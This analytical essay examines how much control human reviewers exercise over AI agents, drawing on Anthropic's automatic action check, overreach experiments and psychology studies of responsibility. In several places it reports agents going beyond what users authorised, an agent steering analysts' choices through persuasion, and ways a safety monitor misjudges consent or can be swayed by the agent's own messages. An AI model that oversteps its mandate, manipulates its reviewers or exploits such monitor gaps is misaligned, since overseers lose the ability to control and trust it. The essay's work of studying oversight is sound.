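These testers clearly did not behave like the first reviewer in the table. Real users refuse 3 per cent of prompts. If they caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands and never refused a safe one, 22 per cent of all prompts would have to be dangerous to produce that refusal rate (0.03 / 0.136). That seems far too high, so most real refusals are probably for other reasons, such as wanting the job done another way.

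These results call for caution, partly because Anthropic was testing its own product, in a post announcing that the check would become the default. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, which may have made them careless, although knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random, so testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have differed from the others in more than fatigue. Willison (2026), a software developer writing on his own blog, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that confirmation fatigue is real and that the check is the better option, but he points out that it would still have let 11 per cent of the commands through.

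The experiment also never ran the two checks together. Each judged the commands without seeing the other's verdict. The calculation below therefore uses Anthropic's published counts to work out what the human's share would have been if both checks had been gates and had reached the same verdicts as in the experiment.

### Sharing out 943 blocks

The check blocked 937 commands, 800 of them alone, so it shared 137 with the testers. That leaves 110 commands that neither stopped.

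| | Check blocks | Check allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refuses | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approves | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the two gates would have blocked 943 commands. The human share of those blocks depends on how one counts the 137.

| Treatment of the 137 shared blocks | Blocks credited to the human | Human share | Check's share | Credited to nobody |
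|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for dependence | 6 | 0.6% | 84.8% | 14.5% |
| Split equally | 74.5 | 7.9% | 92.1% | 0% |
| Human acts first and gets the credit | 143 | 15.2% | 84.8% | 0% |
| Check acts first and gets the credit | 6 | 0.6% | 99.4% | 0% |

The largest share is about 24 times the smallest, although the testers' verdicts are the same in every row. An equal split corresponds to the Shapley value and to the average of Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which is 1 for each of the 6 blocks that only the human made and 1/2 for each of the 137 shared blocks. Felsenthal and Machover's measure gives the human 1/3 for each shared block, so the human's average is 5.5 per cent.

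The last two rows differ only in the order of the gates, which the system's designer chooses. A company that wanted to report more human control could put the person before the check, and the system would still stop the same 943 commands. But the order might change the verdicts. A person who came after the check would see only 116 of the dangerous commands and might stay more alert with fewer prompts, while one who came first might relax, knowing that something else would catch the mistakes. The calculation holds every verdict fixed, so it leaves out both effects.

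The human share can reflect fatigue. If the human acts first and the check keeps blocking 89 per cent, that share falls from about 19 per cent early in a session to about 6 per cent after 50 prompts, whether the two sets of refusals overlap by chance or completely.

The human was pivotal for the 110 commands that neither the testers nor the check stopped, as well as for the 6 that only a tester refused. That makes 116 of 1,053, or 11 per cent, which is the rate at which the check lets dangerous commands through, whatever the testers decide. The testers' power to prevent, in Coleman's sense, would be 1. They could have stopped all 1,053 commands. They refused 143, and their refusal would have been needed to stop 6.

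Claude Code doesn't combine the gates in this way. In its default mode, the check replaces the prompts. The user's permission rules still apply first, except for "allow" rules so broad that they would let commands skip the check. When the check blocks an action, the agent tries another way or asks the user for approval. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the prompts return. The user can therefore still forbid actions in advance and sometimes approve what the check has blocked, but is no longer asked about actions the check lets through.

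### Two checks with the same blind spots

How much the human adds depends on how many bad commands both gates catch, as well as on how often each gate catches one. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands and the check blocked 937, so the overlap could have been anything from 27 to 143. With an overlap of 27, the testers would have caught all 116 dangerous commands that the check missed, while with an overlap of 143 they would have added nothing.

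If the two had judged independently, the expected overlap would be:

1,053 × (143 / 1,053) × (937 / 1,053) ≈ 127

The actual figure was 137, a small excess that greatly reduces what the human adds. If the testers' refusals had been independent of the check, the testers would have caught about 16 commands that it missed, but they caught 6. They refused 14.6 per cent of the commands that the check blocked but only 5.2 per cent of those it let through. If the two were independent, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments. The count of 6 is still small, and a repeat could easily produce 3 or 12.

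The likely explanation is that some dangerous commands look more dangerous than others, so a person and a machine reading the same text find the same ones easy to recognize. Neither influenced the other, so the 137 shared blocks are more like the driver and the emergency brake acting at the same instant than like a reviewer who copies the check.

The testers may also have had less to add because each planted command was clearly dangerous. In its March post, Anthropic described a different test, on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted. An employee had refused the action at the time, or someone had flagged it afterwards. The check missed 17 per cent of these cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes)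 knows whether they meant to let the agent overwrite the project's history, but the check has to infer it.

An attentive human reviewer might therefore catch the very cases that the check handles worst, and an experiment using obviously dangerous commands would hardly show this. Anthropic calls the switch "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve each action by hand, and still recommends that they review high-stakes changes themselves.

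Designers can make a check less dependent on the agent it judges. Anthropic gives its check the user's messages and the agent's bare actions, but leaves out the agent's own messages so that they can't sway the check toward a bad decision. The check did worse on the real cases when Anthropic also included the agent's messages and the results of its earlier actions. Human reviewers, by contrast, usually read the agent's explanation alongside the proposal, and the explanation may be what persuades them.

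### When the human's choice echoes the AI's

A reviewer can agree with an AI system because both are right or because the reviewer is following the system. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision about custody or rehabilitation but in practice often followed the rating, according to a bulletin from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). Officers who judged each case independently could have agreed with the tool just as often if it had been excellent. The bulletin uses the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions made under the influence of a system's recommendations, and advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it were deciding alone.

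One way to tell the two apart is to randomise the advice. Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin did this in a study that Anthropic published in October 2026. According to *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a report by the Romanian news agency Mediafax, they recruited 61 analysts with experience in causal inference. Of these, 50 worked with Claude Code and 11 chose to work without an AI agent. The task was to advise a fictional farmers' cooperative on whether to expand an advisory programme. Each analyst had to choose four times between two reasonable methods, such as two ways of measuring a farm's productivity.

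For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and to give way if the evidence went against it. The analysts didn't know this. They chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, whereas an agent without influence would have matched them about half the time. The rate ranged from 81 per cent for which farms to include to 92 per cent for how to measure productivity, according to *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a report by the Ukrainian outlet Obozrevatel.

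Because a coin decided the agent's preference, the match rate converts directly into a difference-making score. Let p be the probability that an analyst picks an option when the agent favours it, and r the probability when the agent favours the other one. The match rate is (p + 1 − r) / 2, so

p − r = 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72

The analysts made every final choice, so a log would show them as pivotal each time. But the agent made a difference of 0.72 to what they chose by influencing them. Beisbart and Bovens's opinion leader had the same kind of power over a colleague who usually copied the leader's vote.

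Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent gave its arguments switched 60 per cent of the time when it disagreed with them and 6 per cent when it agreed. Afterwards, 77 per cent reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, and 15 per cent said where the arguments came from. In the closing questionnaire, 52 per cent thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had swayed this group about as much as it swayed those who gave it the leading role.

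TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian report, observes that following a sound argument for a reasonable method isn't a failure of judgement. The study is still awkward for the reasons view. Each choice was a case of Kozlovski's reasons underdetermination, which a person is supposed to settle. In the records a person did settle it, but the result largely followed a coin toss. In a passage quoted in The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, the researchers warn that AI preferences that nobody chose could influence policy decisions and the direction of research.

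The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54 per cent of the analysts recommended it, compared with 36 per cent otherwise. TecnoAndroid gives a one-tailed p-value of 0.037 without adjustment, but 0.069 in the main model, which adjusts for the participants' characteristics and misses the usual threshold of 0.05. By then the analysts had numerical results and a fixed threshold for judging them, which probably left less room for persuasion, although the earlier choices could have influenced the numbers. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that the study covered one task and that it had deliberately instructed the agents to favour an option. An agent without such instructions may push less hard.

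The 11 analysts who worked without AI can't serve as a comparison group, because they chose to work that way and had less experience on average. Six of them made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent.

Withholding the advice at random would solve this problem. TecnoAndroid describes research along these lines by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, released in July 2026. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. The AI suggestions were deliberately wrong. People who saw them said "I don't know" far less often, their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for correct answers and penalising wrong ones barely weakened the effect. The wrong suggestions led some people to answer when they would otherwise have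 said they didn't know, which is worse than people simply failing to notice an error.

Expertise doesn't seem to remove the problem. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy dropped significantly at every level of experience.

### Telling a working veto from a rubber stamp

The following table shows what an auditor could expect from reviewers who might all have the same approval record. The third reviewer judges each proposal independently of the automatic check. The fourth has no such check and works with an agent that avoids whatever the reviewer would refuse.

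| Test | Signs everything | Copies the check's verdict | Redundant veto | Anticipated veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant a bad proposal and show a false "safe" verdict | approves | approves | refuses | refuses |
| Plant a bad proposal and show no verdict | approves | depends on the reviewer's own judgement | refuses | refuses |
| Remove the reviewer and let the agent know | no change | no change | no change | agent proposes more bad actions |

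No single test separates all four. Planted proposals measure the reviewer's judgement, but a reviewer can pass them without affecting which proposals get through, as the third column shows. Removing the reviewer measures that effect, but gives the same result for a careless signer as for a careful reviewer whose veto is redundant.

How often the planted proposals appear also affects the result. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which were overreach, meaning they went beyond the user's request. One group approved actions one by one, another left the review to an AI model, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

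The people who approved each action individually refused 142 of 238 overreach prompts, or about 60 per cent, more than four times the rate among Anthropic's professional testers. Each person had only 18 prompts to review, and the actions were everyday ones. More than a third of the prompts were overreach, which reminded them to keep checking. A reviewer who sees one bad command among dozens of harmless ones gets no such reminder. An audit that plants bad proposals far more often than they really occur will therefore probably make reviewers look more vigilant than they normally are.

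In Yan's experiment, people did at least as well as the AI reviewer. The standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than individual approval and 14.5 points less than the AI reviewer, so individual approval blocked about 6 points more than the AI reviewer. In Anthropic's result, the check far outperformed the humans, but this may not carry over to people supervising small numbers of purchases and emails.

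An approval log can mean little, as the group with standing rules shows. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the overreach came back to them as prompts. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants approved 133, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. A log of that simulated day would record 133 human approvals, each of them pivotal, for actions the participants had never requested.

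Some of those approvals may have been sincere, since a person might be pleased that the agent did something extra. Yan separates what a user would like from what the user's task authorised. An auditor therefore has to decide beforehand what counts as a bad proposal, and on what authority. Otherwise, the auditor can't tell a reviewer who disagrees from one who wasn't reading.

The auditor also needs to know how often the reviewer refuses good proposals. The useful number is the difference:

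discrimination = P(refuses if the proposal is bad) − P(refuses if the proposal is good)

This score is 0 both for someone who approves everything and for someone who refuses 3 in 100 requests at random. It has the same form as the graded but-for score, but it varies the reason instead of the choice. In Yan's experiment, most of the actions that the task required went through in all three groups, so the people who approved actions individually were refusing the right ones. Anthropic's experiment gives only the first term of the score for its testers.

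Anthropic reports that an automatic check blocked something in about 10 per cent of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, and takes this as evidence that the check makes a real difference. In Anthropic's March tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. At that rate, if errors are independent, about 10 per cent of sessions with 26 actions each would contain a block even if every action were harmless. A rate of refusals therefore does not show good judgement, whether a machine or a person is refusing.

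Outcomes can help if an auditor matches them to the reviewer's decisions. Suppose a reviewer refuses 3 of 100 invoices, and later checks show that 2 of those 3 were fraudulent, along with 1 of the 97 approved. The reviewer caught 2 of the 3 frauds, while refusing three invoices at random would have caught 0.09 on average. A refused payment never happens, so it has no outcome to check. The company could instead send a random sample of refused and approved invoices to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first decision, or, for software, run the refused command on a disposable copy of the system. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded from its own study of how people use agents that effective oversight will need new kinds of monitoring after deployment, and this sort of follow-up would be part of that monitoring.

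Asking reviewers how much the agent influenced them is no substitute for measuring it, since the analysts who credited themselves with their recommendation were no less influenced by the agent than the others. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which includes three user studies, participants missed small but important errors when they read a detailed display of an agent's steps. A new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

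The anticipated veto is the hardest case to test, because planted proposals show only that the reviewer would refuse them, not that the agent held back because it expected a refusal. The auditor has to change the reviewer's standard and see whether the agent's proposals change. For example, the finance director might tell the reviewer to stop approving invoices without an order number, and the agent might learn of this through one or two refusals. If the agent then stops submitting such invoices, the reviewer's veto is shaping its behaviour, even in months when the log shows only approvals. The log would also show only approvals if the agent kept submitting them and the reviewer signed them, so the auditor cannot tell the two cases apart by checking the log for refusals.

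## How people assign responsibility when choices are redundant

An auditor can test whether a reviewer's refusals stop anything, but a manager or jury assigning responsibility for a fraudulent payment will usually rely on ordinary judgement. Some formal measures appeal to ordinary judgement too. Chockler and Halpern, for example, ask people to judge their definition partly by how well it matches intuition. Psychologists have checked that match by asking people to rate how responsible each member of a group is for a joint result.

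### Teams that pass or fail together

*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) describes several of these tests. In an early one, a participant and three imaginary teammates each estimated how many triangles a complicated figure contained. Under one rule, the team won if anyone gave the correct answer, an either-suffices arrangement with four agents. Under another, everyone had to come within two of the correct number, so one bad answer made the team lose. Participants then rated each player's responsibility from 0 to 10.

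When several players' answers were each enough for the result, participants gave each of those players partial credit or blame. They gave a player less when more of the other answers would have had to change before that player's own answer mattered. The degree of responsibility, 1/(k+1), predicts this pattern, where k is the number of other answers that would have had to change.

A simpler explanation is that people divide a fixed amount of responsibility equally among everyone who succeeded or failed. A later experiment tested this against the score that falls as more changes are needed before a person's choice matters. Players had to click on a moving dot a certain number of times, and the team won only if C, D and at least one of A and B succeeded. B was therefore a backup for A. Suppose A and two others fail, so the team loses. If B succeeded, three changes are needed before A's failure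 matters, and A's score is 1/4. If C succeeded, only D has to change, and A's score is 1/2. Equal division would blame A the same amount in both cases, but participants blamed A more when C had succeeded.

Lagnado and colleagues then looked for cases where 1/(k+1) fails. They recruited 40 people online to judge contestants in a game show based on the dot-clicking task. Participants first rated how critical player A was to the team before anyone had played, a judgement about standing power. One possible predictor of these ratings is A's chance of turning out to be pivotal. If each teammate is equally likely to succeed or fail, that chance is the Penrose-Banzhaf score, and it is the same whether the team needs one success or needs everyone's. A simpler rule gives the full score to a player whose success the team needs, and divides it equally among players who can stand in for one another. The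 ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the simple rule and 0.62 with the chance of being pivotal. Participants' ratings thus differed between the two arrangements, much as Coleman's power to prevent does, although the Penrose-Banzhaf score is the same for both.

Participants next rated A's responsibility for the result from 0 to 100. When A's criticality stayed the same, the ratings followed 1/(k+1) fairly well. They were 48 when it was 1/3, 58 when it was 1/2, and 82 and 90 in two situations where A was pivotal. When 1/(k+1) stayed the same, the ratings changed with A's criticality.

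| Degree of responsibility | Mean rating when A was less critical | Mean rating when A was more critical |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 31 | 54 |
| 1/2 | 25 | 66 |

Participants' ratings could reverse the order given by 1/(k+1). When all four players fail, A is not pivotal and scores only 1/4 if the team needed everyone to succeed, but is pivotal and scores 1 if one success would have been enough. Participants held A more responsible in the first case. A weighted combination of criticality and 1/(k+1) had a correlation of 0.90 with the ratings, compared with 0.77 for 1/(k+1) alone. Replacing 1/(k+1) in that combination with the plain but-for test lowers the correlation only to 0.89, so the main evidence for the graded score is the situations where A was not pivotal but still got a substantial rating.

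Oversight has the same two structures. If a payment needs approval from four reviewers and all four refuse, each refusal is redundant. If four guards watch a theft that any one of them could stop, and none does, each guard is pivotal. The game-show ratings suggest that people would hold each reviewer more responsible for the blocked payment than each guard for the theft. Lagnado and colleagues connect the second case to the bystander effect, in which people feel less responsible for helping when others could help too. Each guard could still have stopped the theft alone, so a low responsibility rating is a poor measure of how much control the guard had.

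### Votes that nobody expected

Players in these games tried to succeed and sometimes failed, whereas a reviewer makes a decision. Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum tested 1/(k+1) on decisions instead in *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*. They created 170 scenarios in which a committee of three or five voted on a policy, varying the members' parties, which party backed the policy, how many votes it needed to pass, and how each member voted. Each of 208 participants judged 17 scenarios, rating from 0 to 100 how responsible a member on the winning side was for the result.

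Ratings rose with 1/(k+1) however many votes the policy needed, but they depended more on how surprising the vote was. In the fullest model, raising a member's 1/(k+1) from 1/5 to 1 adds about 12 points to the rating. Being one of five people who voted the same way, instead of the only one, lowers it by about 22 points. Ratings were about 4 points higher for members who voted against their own party's position, and about 9 points higher for votes in favour of a policy than for votes against one. A model with only 1/(k+1) and criticality explained 33 per cent of the variation in the average ratings, and the fullest model explained 62 per cent.

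How surprising a vote is doesn't change what the voter could have done. If a payment needs five approvals and gets all five, each approver is pivotal and has a degree of responsibility of 1. If four approve and the fifth refuses, the fifth is also pivotal and has the same score, but this evidence suggests people would hold the lone refuser considerably more responsible. That may be one reason people think of refusals and overlook approvals when they praise a safeguard, although the reviewer has the same power in both cases.

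### Being easy to replace

In these games and votes, every redundant agent had done something. A backup can also be redundant without ever acting, like an emergency brake that stays idle because the driver slowed early. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, studied this kind of redundancy in three experiments, each with 100 participants. They described a village where building a ship takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. Somebody of each trade helped, and the ship got built. Participants saw how many other carpenters, blacksmiths and tailors lived in the village, and rated how responsible each helper was. Wu and Gerstenberg expected responsibility to fall as replaceability rose:

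replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Each p is the probability that a particular replacement would have stepped in. With one backup that works with probability q, replaceability is q, so the driver with an emergency brake made a difference of 1 − q. The experiments test whether people assign less responsibility as better backups lower this difference-making score.

It falls, but only part of the way. In the first experiment the line that best fits the ratings of the craftspeople is roughly

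rating = 88 − 28 × replaceability

By that line, a helper whom someone else would certainly have replaced still gets about 60 out of 100. The difference-making score for the same helper is 0. The second experiment varied how busy the replacements were. A helper with four readily available replacements got 63, and one with four busy replacements got 70, so participants considered more than the number of replacements. The fitted line was flatter than in the first experiment, dropping from 77 to 64 as replaceability went from 0 to 1.

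In each experiment, half the participants judged gears in a machine instead of people, and their ratings also fell as spare gears became easier to find. People don't make moral judgements about gears, so at least part of the fall reflects a judgement about causes.

Participants disagreed in ways the averages don't show. A model in which replacements make no difference best fit 18 of the 50 people who judged craftspeople in the first experiment, and 17 of 50 in the second. One participant, whose reasoning was close to the contribution view, explained that the ship needed all three trades, so the three helpers shared equally in its success however many others were available. Most participants, however, also took some account of what would have happened otherwise.

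The third experiment varied how likely the helper had been to help. One theory implies that people get less responsibility when they were bound to act, because it is hard to imagine them doing otherwise. When the helpers were craftspeople, their own availability had no clear effect on how much responsibility they got. When the helpers were gears, the more reliable part tended to get more responsibility, contrary to the theory. So a driver who always brakes in time probably doesn't get less credit for being predictable.

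Every ship in these experiments got built, so the results concern credit more than blame. The replacements were also of the same kind as the helper, so the experiments did not test whether an automatic brake reduces a driver's credit the way a second carpenter reduces the first's.

### A human and a machine at the wheel

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked who gets the blame when a car with two drivers kills a pedestrian. One is the main driver and the other stands by to intervene, and each can be a human or a machine. Their 2018 preprint, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, reports three studies with 786, 382 and 586 participants. In the cases most relevant to redundancy, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the standby driver does nothing. Either driver could have saved the pedestrian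 by swerving, so each is pivotal, and the but-for test and 1/(k+1) both give each driver a score of 1.

When both drivers made mistakes, participants blamed the human more than the machine, by about 17 points in the first study and 13 in the second. The ratings for machines combine the car with the company behind it, and combine blame with causal responsibility because the answers to those two questions did not differ significantly. When only one driver made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian whom the other would have avoided, the gap was only a few points and not statistically significant. In the second study, an erring human got about 83 and an erring machine about 78. Participants also rated human and machine drivers as equally competent, so doubts about the machine's skill do not explain the result. The gap did not appear in the third study, where drivers had to choose between killing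 one pedestrian and killing five.

A machine's rating also depended on its partner, even when the machine did the same thing. In the first study, a machine that drove into the pedestrian got 68 when another machine was standing by, and 57 when a human was. In the second, a fully autonomous car got 76, while a machine main driver with a human standby got 60. A manufacturer could therefore reduce its share of the blame by adding a human standby, even one who never intervenes. Awad and colleagues worry that juries with these intuitions would regulate shared-control cars too weakly, and suggest that national rules may be needed.

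The studies differ on whether it matters who has the last chance to act. A machine on standby got 11 points less blame than a machine that was the main driver in the second study, but only about 1 point less in the first. Participants also gave some blame to people and companies with no part in the driving, such as the passenger in a fully autonomous car. A passenger who cannot steer or stop the car has no control over the collision on any of the four views, except perhaps through the decision to get in.

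In these stories both drivers fail to act, whereas *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, by Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, studies a human and an AI who take turns. They share a car on a small map and have to reach the human's workplace in time. The human knows which roads are closed, and the AI knows where traffic is heavy. At some point the AI asks whether to switch drivers, the human decides, and whoever is then in control drives the rest of the way. The car arrived too late in every trial shown to the 50 participants.

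The 16 trials formed eight pairs. The drive was identical within a pair, but a traffic spot that the car never reached was clear in one trial and congested in the other. If the human had made the other choice about switching, the car would have arrived in time in the clear trial but still been late in the congested one. Participants rated the human only 6.5 points higher out of 100, on average, when the other choice would have worked. The 95 per cent interval runs from −0.8 to 13.8, so the true effect could be zero.

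Whether the human had decided sensibly, given what they knew, seemed to matter more. The human's average responsibility rating was higher after a bad decision than after a good one, while the AI's stayed the same. Tsirtsis and colleagues propose a model that combines how expected the other choice was with how likely it was to succeed. Its predictions correlated at 0.83 with the average ratings of the human, compared with 0.38 for a model that uses only the time the human spent driving. For the AI, time spent driving predicted ratings better (0.96 against 0.64), although the AI's ratings varied little between trials. When each participant's ratings of the human were fitted separately, time spent driving fit best for 21 of the 50 people, and the chance that the other choice would have succeeded, taken alone, fit best for only 3.

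Time at the wheel is a cruder measure of contribution than the NESS test, because it counts how much of the work an agent did and ignores whether any of it was necessary. By that standard, a person who spends ten seconds approving an AI agent's four-hour task has contributed almost nothing, even if the task could not have happened without the approval. The sample is small and every trial ended in failure, so it would be rash to conclude that most people judge AI systems by time spent.

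### Who chose the method

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used stories in which neither agent is a backup for the other. In each story, a user gives an AI system an instruction, the AI breaks into bank accounts, and people lose money. About 160 participants each read one of three versions and rated from 0 to 100 how far the user and the AI caused the losses and how much each was to blame.

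| Who decided | User as cause | AI as cause | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Participants also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each agent, a graded version of the but-for question. In the first version, their answers were almost the same for the user and the AI, 24 and 22 out of 100. But the causal ratings differed by 20 points and the blame ratings by 39, so something other than judged difference-making must explain the gap. Carro and Lagnado point to autonomy, since the AI in that version only carried out orders. This fits the reasons view better than the other three, because the higher ratings went to whichever agent had chosen the harmful method.

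It also mattered which agent was human. Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles for another 160 people, so that an AI told a human to make money by hacking bank accounts and the human did it. The human's causal rating was then about 83 and the AI's about 57. The human's rating had been 82 when a human gave the order and an AI carried it out. People therefore rated the human as more of a cause than the AI in both positions, and the answers to the but-for question again showed no significant difference. A score calculated from the causal structure alone must be the same for a human and an AI in the same position.

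In another version, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's causal rating dropped from 51 to 25. They connect this to earlier findings that redundancy reduces each agent's responsibility. But the two components are not redundant, since the theft needed both. The user is as pivotal as before, so 1/(k+1) stays at 1. The drop resembles the fall in a reviewer's score when an analyst splits one automatic check into three rules, except that splitting the AI into two components should not change the user's score. The two ratings also come from separately recruited groups, with average ages of 38 and 45, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

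Adding a developer who had skipped the safety tests also lowered the user's rating and left the AI's largely unchanged. A company can therefore shift blame towards or away from the user by describing its product as several systems, or by reminding people of who built it, without changing what the user could do.

### Judged responsibility and measured control

Participants in these experiments answered questions about responsibility, blame or causes, not about how much control anyone had, and the choice of word can matter. They gave similar answers about blame and causal responsibility for the crashed cars, but they rated the AI that hacked on the user's orders 62 as a cause and only 47 for blame.

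People may also have been judging the person as well as the event. In the triangle game, a player who missed by four got more blame than one who missed by three, although both misses were too large under the rule and hurt the team equally. Blaming the larger miss more makes sense when choosing future teammates. It would be a flaw in a measure of control, as would raising a person's score for voting against their party or lowering it for being human. A measure of control therefore need not match any of these ratings.

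The experiments challenge measures that claim to describe responsibility more than they challenge measures of control. Participants gave substantial responsibility ratings to agents who made no difference, so but-for dependence is a poor account of what people mean by responsibility. They also gave very different ratings to agents with the same degree of responsibility, so 1/(k+1) is at most one factor in their judgments. The results do not count against the view that an agent who makes no difference has zero control, as long as that zero is not taken to measure blame. The replaceability effect even gives this view some support, because people lower their ratings as the difference an agent makes gets smaller.

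Most participants were recruited online and read about imaginary events. Someone who has lost money to a real fraud, or who must defend a verdict to eleven other jurors, may weigh the same facts differently. Carro and Lagnado note that their method records what people report, not how they behave.

### When a backup changes what people do

Redundancy affects control itself if people take less care because they know there is a backup. Wu and Gerstenberg describe an experiment by Falk and Szech in which participants could accept money for the death of a mouse. More of them agreed when they traded in a market than when they decided alone. Traders can tell themselves that if they refuse, somebody else will accept. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from that thought, because a market also differs from a private decision in other ways, such as having a willing trading partner.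 To isolate redundancy, an experiment has to keep the decision the same and vary only the chance that someone else will bring about the same result.

For a reviewer, the possible damage is easy to calculate. Let d be the share of bad payments that the reviewer catches when working alone, d′ the share that the reviewer catches when there is an automatic check as well, and c the share that the check catches. If their mistakes are independent, then

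bad payments that get through without the check = 1 − d

bad payments that get through with the check = (1 − c)(1 − d′)

The table uses invented numbers for a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of bad payments when working alone.

| Check catches | Reviewer catches once the check exists | Bad payments that get through |
|---|---|---|
| no check | 60% | 40% |
| 90% | 60% | 4% |
| 90% | 20% | 8% |
| 30% | 60% | 28% |
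| 30% | 20% | 56% |

With a good check, the reviewer's loss of care doubles the number of bad payments that get through, but the company is still much better off than before. A weak check leaves the company worse off than it would be with no check at all.

Several of the control measures would not reflect this. The reviewer's veto still works, so Coleman's power to prevent stays at 1. The reviewer's chance of being pivotal for a bad payment is 1 − c, however careful the reviewer is. Discrimination, the gap between the refusal rates for bad and good proposals, does fall, from 0.6 to 0.2 if the reviewer never refuses a good payment. On the reasons view the reviewer has lost control, although the rules and the reviewer's powers have not changed.

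How people assign responsibility may affect how much care reviewers take. A reviewer who expects to share the credit with the software has less reason to read carefully, while one who expects to take most of the blame if both miss a fraud, as the human drivers did for the crashes, has more. Ratings of imaginary craftspeople and drivers do not show which effect is stronger for actual reviewers.

A company can estimate d′ and d by experiment. It could tell a random half of its reviewers that an automatic check will look at every payment they approve, tell the other half that there will be no further check, and plant the same bad invoices in both queues. To be honest with the reviewers, it would have to process each group's payments as described. The first group's refusal rate estimates d′ and the second group's estimates d, so the company doesn't need to ask anyone who was responsible.
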